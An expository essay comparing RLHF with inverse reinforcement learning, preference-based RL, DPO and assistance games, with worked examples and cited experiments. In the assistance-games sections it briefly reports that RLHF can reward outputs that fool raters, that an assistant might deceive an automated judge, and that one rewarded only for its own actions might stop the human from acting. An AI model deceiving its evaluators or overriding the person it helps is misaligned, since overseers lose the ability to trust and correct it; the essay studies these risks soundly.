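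The inferred reward worked better as an addition to imitation than as a replacement for it when demonstrations were plentiful. When there were few demonstrations, it outperformed imitation even without a fine-tuning step.

The helpfulness and harmlessness ratings might explain these gains, since they already contain another model's judgement of quality. To check, Wiliński and colleagues trained a policy on the average of the two ratings, without the classifier. When training started from the original model, this policy did as well as PARED, at 72.4%. When it started from the fine-tuned model, the policy reached only 73.8%, worse than fine-tuning alone. The demonstrations therefore improved the reward in the second case, but apparently not in the first.

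OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the results by comparing answers, with no people doing either task. Despite the title, the experiment shows that an inferred reward can help one language model imitate another.

### Was IRL already in the recipe?

Researchers added IRL to language model training in 2024, which suggests that RLHF did not already contain it. Under the narrow definition of IRL, this is true of InstructGPT, because its reward came from rankings.

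Sun and van der Schaar could reply that they use "IRL" for any method that infers a reward from human data. By that definition, RLHF was a form of IRL from the start, and the newer methods only extend it to another kind of data. This usage is consistent, but it does not show that RLHF descended from IRL. Akrour's methods also inferred a score from human judgements, so they would count as IRL too, and the distinction between the two ancestors would disappear without any new historical evidence.

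Another possible reply is that imitation was already a simple form of IRL. In *Inverse-RLignment* (2024), Sun and van der Schaar treat fine-tuning and adversarial imitation, which Ho and Ermon introduced, as two ways to bring a model's answers closer to the demonstrator's. Both minimise a KL divergence, but in opposite directions, so fine-tuning penalises a model for giving low probability to anything the demonstrator writes, while adversarial imitation penalises it for writing what the demonstrator would not. Wulfmeier and colleagues' formula also connects the two fields, because it becomes fine-tuning when λ is zero.

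However, Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the reward implied by a trained model was higher for better outputs. On summaries, its correlation with a standard quality score was 0.64 after IRL and −0.05 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its correlation with correct answers in mathematics was 0.17 after IRL and −0.02 after fine-tuning. We can describe fine-tuning mathematically as a special case of IRL, but in these tests it produced almost no usable information about the goal. InstructGPT's demonstration step is therefore weak evidence of descent from IRL.

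RLHF could still descend from IRL even though IRL was applied to language models late. The automatic labels that Ibarz and colleagues used for Atari games in 2018 were already close to what RFT does with text, but OpenAI's language model teams did not adopt them. Li and colleagues' work was new for language models, but it brought back an idea that an earlier version of RLHF had borrowed from IRL.

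### Comparisons without a reward model

While IRL researchers were adding a reward to the demonstration step, others were training on comparisons without a reward model. Some early PbRL methods had also learned policies directly from preferences, but Kaufmann and colleagues write that hardly anyone used this approach for a long time, until researchers fine-tuning language models took a new interest in it.

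The best-known example is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the same one that RFT uses, and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. Developers can put the remaining term into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model itself to fit people's choices. DPO still has an implied reward, so Sun and van der Schaar can include it in IRL.

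In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) describe their method as PbRL and count RLHF for language models as PbRL too. DPO compares complete answers to the same prompt, and its derivation assumes that each action has only one possible result. SP3O can compare short clips that begin in different situations, even if actions have uncertain results.

The agent acts under its current policy, and the system cuts its behaviour into clips and pairs them. Evaluators vote on each pair, and the algorithm inverts the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate the difference in return between the two clips. If 38 of 50 votes favour clip A, the estimated difference is the natural logarithm of 38/12, or about 1.15. The algorithm does not train a network to predict votes on other clips. It uses the estimated difference to decide how much more probable to make the actions in A, with PPO-style limits to keep the policy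 from changing too much at once.

Assmus and colleagues also changed the model of human judgement in SP3O, where a clip's score includes the evaluator's estimate of what will happen after it ends. The 2017 method left this out. Scores for very short clips depend heavily on the estimate, which may be wrong. Longer clips reduce this dependence, but an evaluator can judge fewer of them in the same time. In one simulated robot task, the best clip length increased with the amount of behaviour the evaluators could watch.

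On three simulated robots, SP3O did better than other methods that don't use a reward model when episodes were longest, provided the researchers chose a suitable clip length. They also used it to train a language model to write less toxic text, based on comparisons between single sentences. On this task, SP3O beat a version of DPO. It matched an older method that compared whole passages, and beat that method when the model was allowed to write longer passages. Programs supplied the preferences in both experiments.

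SP3O is a counterexample to the claim that learning from preferences is generally IRL. Its theory assumes that people's choices reflect a hidden reward, but the algorithm estimates only the difference between two particular clips. It never recovers a reward function, the component that makes RLHF resemble IRL, so PbRL can work without one.

SP3O reduces complexity but needs fresh comparisons throughout training. With episodes of 1,000 steps and clips of 50, the robot experiments would use 900 pairs per update and 50 votes per pair, or 4.5 million votes over 100 updates. Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 comparisons to train simulated robots, because their reward model could score new behaviour without asking anyone.

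## What each ancestry supports in claims of continuity

Commentators make four claims about how RLHF relates to the older programme of learning human values: that it is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) under another name, that it replaced IRL and left its agenda behind, that the objections to IRL also apply to RLHF, and that its success vindicates value learning. These claims are hard to reconcile, because RLHF cannot have replaced IRL if the two are the same, and its success needs explaining if it has all of IRL's faults.

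### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Sun and van der Schaar count RLHF as IRL because it infers people's objectives from their feedback. The best technical argument for treating the two as one method comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They interpret feedback as a choice from a set of options, and assume that people are more likely to choose options with a higher reward:

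P(c) = exp(α r(c)) / [sum of exp(α r) over all the options]

Here r(c) is the return of the trajectory that option c stands for, and α measures how reliably the person picks the best option. In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories the person sees. In a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have performed, although nobody lists them.

Suppose a task has only three possible trajectories, with returns of 2, 1 and 0, and α is 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. A person asked for a demonstration performs the best trajectory with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. If she instead compares the best trajectory with the second best, she prefers the best with probability 7.39/10.11, or 0.73. The two calculations differ only in whether they include the worst trajectory.

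A larger set of options makes a choice more informative. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug. The reward has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal. If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal, her answer doesn't show whether she wants the robot to get there. A demonstration can show this because she could have ended it somewhere else.

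A choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, while a demonstration with two possible actions at each of 50 steps could provide up to 50. *Learning Preferences* (2022) describes the low information content of comparisons as an important limitation, especially in robotics, where human data are expensive, but reports that comparative feedback can still outperform IRL from demonstrations alone. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations worked better early on, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons worked better later. Ibarz and colleagues had used the two in that order to train their Atari agents.

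The larger set is also easier to get wrong, because researchers have to guess what the person could have done. Suppose the best of the three trajectories requires faster reflexes than any human has, so she demonstrates the one with a return of 1. The formula gives this demonstration a probability of 0.24 under her true reward, but 0.33 under a reward of zero for everything. An IRL algorithm would count her best effort as evidence that she doesn't care about the task. If the set contained only the two trajectories she can perform, the probabilities would be 0.73 and 0.5, and the demonstration would correctly count as evidence for her true reward. Comparisons avoid this problem because researchers know exactly which two options she saw.

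RLHF also avoids IRL's main computational burden because its set of alternatives is smaller. To fit a reward, an algorithm raises the return of whatever the person chose and lowers the returns of the alternatives in proportion to how probable they were. After a demonstration of the best trajectory in the example, it raises that trajectory's return with a weight of 0.33 and lowers the other two with weights of 0.24 and 0.09. In a realistic task, a demonstration has too many alternatives to list, whereas a comparison has only one, which the system has already recorded.

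### Why a shared formula is weak evidence of descent

Jeon and colleagues apply their formula to nine kinds of evidence from earlier research, including demonstrations and comparisons, though they had to modify some of the original methods to make them fit. When someone switches a robot off, for example, she could have left it running, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than standing still. A neat row of shoes by the door is also evidence of what people want, since somebody could have left them scattered. The formula groups methods by a common structure, whatever their history, so fitting it does not show that a method is an ancestor of RLHF.

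The order of events also weakens the historical claim. Jeon and colleagues published their framework three years after Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons. The choice rule is older than both IRL and RLHF. Jeon and colleagues also note that most work on comparisons belongs to preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), where an algorithm may learn a policy without recovering a reward.

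The two groups were in contact, however. Anca Dragan co-wrote both this paper and the one on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The acknowledgements thank Christiano for feedback and Dylan Hadfield-Menell for his views on how demonstrations relate to comparisons. Researchers on both sides were therefore discussing a unified account by 2020, when RLHF already had its basic algorithm.

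Inferring a hidden reward is also only one way to interpret RLHF's mathematics. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2024), from Google DeepMind, presents learning from comparisons as density estimation, or estimating a probability distribution from data. The Bradley–Terry model permits this because the exponential of a score can serve as a relative probability. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, we can say that A is worth one point more to the person, or that A is about 2.7 times as probable as B in a distribution that describes her judgements. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but the second doesn't refer to any goal she is pursuing. The claim that RLHF is "really" IRL therefore depends on which interpretation one chooses.

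### What unlimited data would reveal

Demonstrations and comparisons are not interchangeable, because they leave different features of the reward undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* by working out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of each kind.

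A perfect expert reveals only which actions are best, while the mistakes of a noisily optimal one also show how strong her preferences are.

Cao and colleagues, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a demonstrator who values variety in her actions as well as reward, as in maximum entropy IRL. If she takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), every reward of this form explains her behaviour exactly:

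r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

Here λ is the value she puts on variety, E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states, and v can be any function of the state. Suppose that λ is 1 and that a woman at a fork goes to a café 73% of the time and to a library 27% of the time, with v equal to zero at both destinations. Setting v to 1.31 at the fork gives rewards of about 1 for the café and 0 for the library, while setting it to 11.31 gives about 11 and 10. Watching her in several environments narrows the range of rewards that fit, because a single reward then has to explain all her behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the same difficulty in a single environment by estimating one representative of the rewards that fit.

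The terms in v are an example of potential shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which policies are best. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the woman walks from home to the fork, then on to the café or the library. Under one reward function, she gets 1 for entering the café and 0 for everything else. Under another, she gets 9 for reaching the fork, then −9 for the café or −10 for the library. Under both, the return from home is 0.9 for the café outing and 0 for the library outing, so neither her demonstrations nor her comparisons of complete outings can distinguish the two reward functions.

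Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two reward functions. Suppose someone compares the walk from home to the fork with the walk from the fork to the café. Under the first reward function she prefers the second clip 73% of the time, and under the other she almost never does.

Demonstrations are also ambiguous in a more serious way, because people choose actions before they know the results. Suppose walking to the café is worth 0 to the woman, and she can also take a bus that is late half the time. An on-time ride might be worth 4 to her and a late one −2, or both might be worth 1. The bus is worth 1 on average in either case, so she takes it equally often. But if she compares a late ride with a walk, she will choose the late ride 12% of the time if it is worth −2, and 73% of the time if it is worth 1.

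The difference matters when the environment changes. If the bus starts running late on 90% of mornings, its average value falls to −1.4 under the first set of values but stays at 1 under the second, so a robot that plans her journey needs the right set. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the environment has changed, the reward inferred from demonstrations can be wrong by any amount. The result assumes that a reward can depend on what happens after an action as well as on the action.

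The table compares the kinds of data, leaving aside the rewards of events that never occur.

| Unlimited data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect expert | everything except which actions are best |
| Behaviour of an expert with the assumed kind of noise | potential shaping, and how reward is divided among the possible results of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | potential shaping |
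| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | at least the scale of the reward, and in some environments nearly everything except the order |

A judge who makes errors tells us more than one who makes none. A perfect judge always picks the better clip, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 100. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model errs more often on close cases, so we can estimate the size of the gap from her error rate. The size matters because order alone is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. If a woman prefers the café to the library and the library to home, we still cannot tell whether she would give up a sure visit to the library for an even chance of the café or home.

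The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on an assumption about mistakes. Skalse and colleagues point out that the result holds only if the person's mistakes match the assumed noise exactly and each comparison is repeated enough times to measure how often the person prefers each clip. In InstructGPT's data, many disagreements are between different contractors. If 73% of contractors prefer response A, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 1. But that 73% could come from a group where everyone slightly prefers A, or from one where 73% strongly prefer A and 27% strongly prefer B.

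RLHF for language models also uses a narrower set of comparisons than the theorem allows. People compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change any prediction. These constants don't matter if the model answers one prompt and stops. In a longer conversation, though, the model's answer influences what the user asks next, and comparing responses to one prompt doesn't show which next prompt would be better for the user. The ambiguity in the bus example doesn't affect language models much, because writing a token has only one possible result.

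### Separating values from errors

In online discussions of AI alignment, people sometimes describe RLHF as IRL and raise the standard objections to IRL against it. Others reply that those objections concern people who perform a task badly, while RLHF only requires people to judge how well it is done. Each side is partly right, and Christiano's 2015 objection about human error best shows why.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this objection mathematically. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows her complete policy π still has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

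Many pairs of reward function and planner fit the same behaviour. A woman who always goes to the café may want the café and plan well, or want the library and reliably do the opposite of what would get her there. She may also want nothing and go to the café out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. Watching her in more environments does not necessarily help, because a planner that departs from good planning in one environment can do so in all of them.

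When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails to identify what a person wants from her behavior. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that describes the woman's policy needs only a few more lines to become "she wants nothing and follows this policy". Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes little extra code, so an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the true one.

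A realistic account of her goals and biases is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this last part qualitatively and present it as a conjecture. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone.

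Armstrong and Mindermann consider observed behaviour in general and do not discuss comparisons, but answering questions is also behaviour. A contractor who always picks the clip she likes better gives the same answers as one with opposite tastes who always presses the wrong key. The two cannot be told apart from their answers, so RLHF also depends on the normative assumption that people usually pick what they consider better.

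This assumption is much more plausible for a comparison than for a demonstration. To demonstrate how to run a company, a person has to foresee consequences, remember her plans and carry them out, and she can fail at any of these. To compare two finished results, she only has to look at them and answer. This avoids most planning errors but not errors of evaluation. Researchers can reduce errors of evaluation by changing the question, as Christiano and colleagues did when they added lines to a picture so that people could judge depth.

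A developer who only wants the reward model to predict which response a contractor will choose does not need to separate values from the remaining errors, and can check the predictions against real choices. The objection still applies if the developer says that the scores represent what people value. The contractors who preferred summaries made of copied sentences may have liked copying or used it as a quick test of accuracy, and their choices do not show which.

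Only some of the other objections to IRL apply to RLHF. Those about finding and surpassing a demonstrator do not, although a learner may still struggle to improve once people can't tell which of its answers is better. The objection that IRL assumes a single reward function explains the data does apply, because RLHF makes the same assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 73% to 27%, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts a tie every time. PbRL algorithms that learn a ranking or a policy directly from preferences need not assume a single reward function, so the objection is weaker against PbRL in general than against the form RLHF uses.

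### What people judge when they compare clips

Learning from comparisons also requires a correct account of what people are comparing. The 2017 method assumes that people compare the two clips' partial returns, meaning the sum of the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed instead that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

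*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, illustrates the difference with an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the agent takes two steps towards the goal in one clip and two steps away in another. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the 2017 model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The steps towards the goal involve no regret. Each step away adds two points of regret, one for the step itself and one for the extra distance, for a total of 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time.

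Knox and colleagues found that the regret model described human preferences better than partial return did and led to better learned rewards. They also showed that regret can identify a reward in cases where partial return cannot. They left deep learning for future work, so the size of the effect in a system like the 2017 one is uncertain. But the results support what a reviewer of the 2017 paper suspected, that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks.

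The regret model brings learning from comparisons closer to IRL. Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, so fitting a reward means solving a control problem, as in IRL. For two single actions in the same state, the regret model also gives the same probabilities as Ramachandran and Amir's model of a demonstrator, because both depend on how good each action is if the agent acts optimally afterwards. If Knox and colleagues are right, RLHF can fit a reward with less computation than IRL only because it simplifies human judgement.

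The follow-up paper examines what happens if people judge by regret but researchers assume they judge by partial return. The reward model would then learn something close to negative regret, which the researchers would use as a reward. This can be fairly harmless in an unchanged environment, because only the best actions have zero regret, so an agent that avoids regret still acts well. However, the learned rewards depend on what was possible in the training environment. If a wall later blocks the shortest route, they may still be highest for moves in the blocked direction.

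When people compare complete responses to a single prompt, the difference in regret equals the difference in reward, because both responses start from the same point and nothing follows them. Knox's objection is therefore serious for robots and games, where people compare short clips from different situations, but it has little force against the way InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors.

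### What RLHF lacks as an assistance game

Christiano makes a version of the claim that RLHF replaced older research. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that much historical work on alignment "addresses subsets of the problems solved by RLHF" but not the important ways RLHF fails. He adds that much of it is necessary only if RLHF needs too much human data. He was writing about alignment research in general, but the point applies to inferring rewards from demonstrations, whose advantage over comparisons is that each example provides more information.

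The best reply comes from researchers working on CIRL, now more often called assistance games. They argue that RLHF leaves out the most important part of the agenda, a machine that remains uncertain about what people want and acts accordingly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, 2025) describes two faults in RLHF. People can give high ratings to unhelpful behaviour that fools them, which rewards deception. Training also usually rewards one highly rated response at a time, which does little to encourage clarifying questions.

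Suppose a request has two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an answer scores 1 if it fits the intended meaning and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses the likelier meaning scores 0.6 on average. Asking first and then answering correctly might score 0.9, with 0.1 deducted for the inconvenience to the user. But if raters see only the next message, they may give the question 0.3 because it contains no answer, and training then favours the guess. Raters could compare whole conversations instead, so the problem comes from how developers usually apply RLHF rather than from learning from comparisons itself.

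In an assistance game, the assistant learns about the goal while it pursues it. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to a single-agent reinforcement learning problem with a hidden state. The hidden state includes the human's goal, and her actions provide evidence about it. The assistant can therefore wait for information, ask for it, or start on the parts of the job that are the same whatever she wants.

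### Building houses with an uncertain assistant

Researchers had previously solved only very small assistance games, mostly with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft. A human sees the plan of a house, and an assistant that cannot see it helps her build. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, which allows about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human and the assistant share a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one. The assistant can help with some tasks, such as digging a foundation, while knowing little about the plan, but it needs to know much more to help with decorations.

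The researchers first tried PPO with a simulated human. The assistant learned to do almost nothing, because its early attempts to place blocks were usually wrong. PPO did slightly better when they rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and further encouraged it to place correct blocks. They warn that rewarding only its own actions could be dangerous, since an assistant might then stop the human from acting so it could do the work itself.

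AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network uses the full history to predict both the plan and the human's next move. A search algorithm adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to evaluate possible sequences of actions. In the same test, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of PPO.

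Training also required a realistic simulated human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and tested eight models of their behaviour. A model that chose good actions with some randomness, much like the expert that IRL assumes, predicted people's actions far worse than a model that imitated the recordings (prediction error of 12.2 versus 1.9). The best models for training an assistant combined imitation with some planning. The first model's poor predictions are evidence against the usual IRL model of human behaviour, in a task simple enough that one might have expected that model to work.

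The researchers then compared three assistants, each working with one of these combined models. One predicted the human's next action and took it when confident, like software that completes a programmer's code. Another was that same predictor fine-tuned on recordings of an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
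|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Predictor | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned predictor | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

On a five-point scale for helpfulness, real people gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the fine-tuned predictor 1.7, and an expert human assistant 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero learned from corrections, and if it built several walls too high and the person removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

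These results show, in a much larger problem than before, that a machine can act usefully while it is still uncertain about a goal. They do not show that assistance games work better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not train an RLHF assistant. The researchers explain that people would find it hard to compare single moves, such as a step left and a step up. The fine-tuned predictor corresponds only to InstructGPT's demonstration step.

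The game also avoids the problem that RLHF was meant to solve. A program scored each block against the plan, so the reward didn't have to be learned from human judgement during training. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting descriptions of tasks, having one model play the user, and having another judge whether the assistant completed the task. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge, which is given the real task. But the assistant might deceive the judge instead, and the developer still has to decide which tasks and standards to include.

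Research on assistance games has continued, although RLHF replaced it in commercial practice. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), another paper co-authored by Russell, present the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for games that a human and an assistant play repeatedly. They measure how far the pair's total reward falls below that of the best joint strategy in hindsight. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents* lists the subject among current approaches to AI safety.

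"Left behind" is a fairer description if RLHF descends from CIRL, because it then dropped the assistant's uncertainty and the human's role as a player. If it descends from PbRL, it dropped much less, since it kept the loop that Akrour's group had used. The two histories overlap in the work of Alan Fern. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the assistance game to both the CIRL paper and a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues, and Fern had worked with Wilson in 2012 on learning from comparisons of short clips.

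### Success as evidence for value learning

Some people in online debates argue that RLHF is progress on the problem that value learning set out to solve, because rewards learned from human feedback can be optimised further than earlier rewards before they produce unintended behaviour. Critics answer that RLHF is ordinary reinforcement learning with hired workers as the source of reward, and that reinforcement learning was already the standard example of the problem. People rarely claim outright that RLHF has taught machines human values.

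The modest version has good support. In the backflip experiment and in InstructGPT, people used comparisons to communicate goals that are hard to write down. Christiano called this narrow value learning, and PbRL researchers wanted it from the beginning.

Good behaviour is weak evidence that a machine has learned what people value. Skalse and colleagues show that many different rewards lead to the same optimal policy in a given environment, so the policy can be right when the reward is wrong. A better test is to use the learned reward to train a new agent or to use it in a changed environment, where its errors can affect behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues reused reward models to train new Atari agents, and the models failed this test in three games, even though they had been good enough to train one agent under continuing human supervision.
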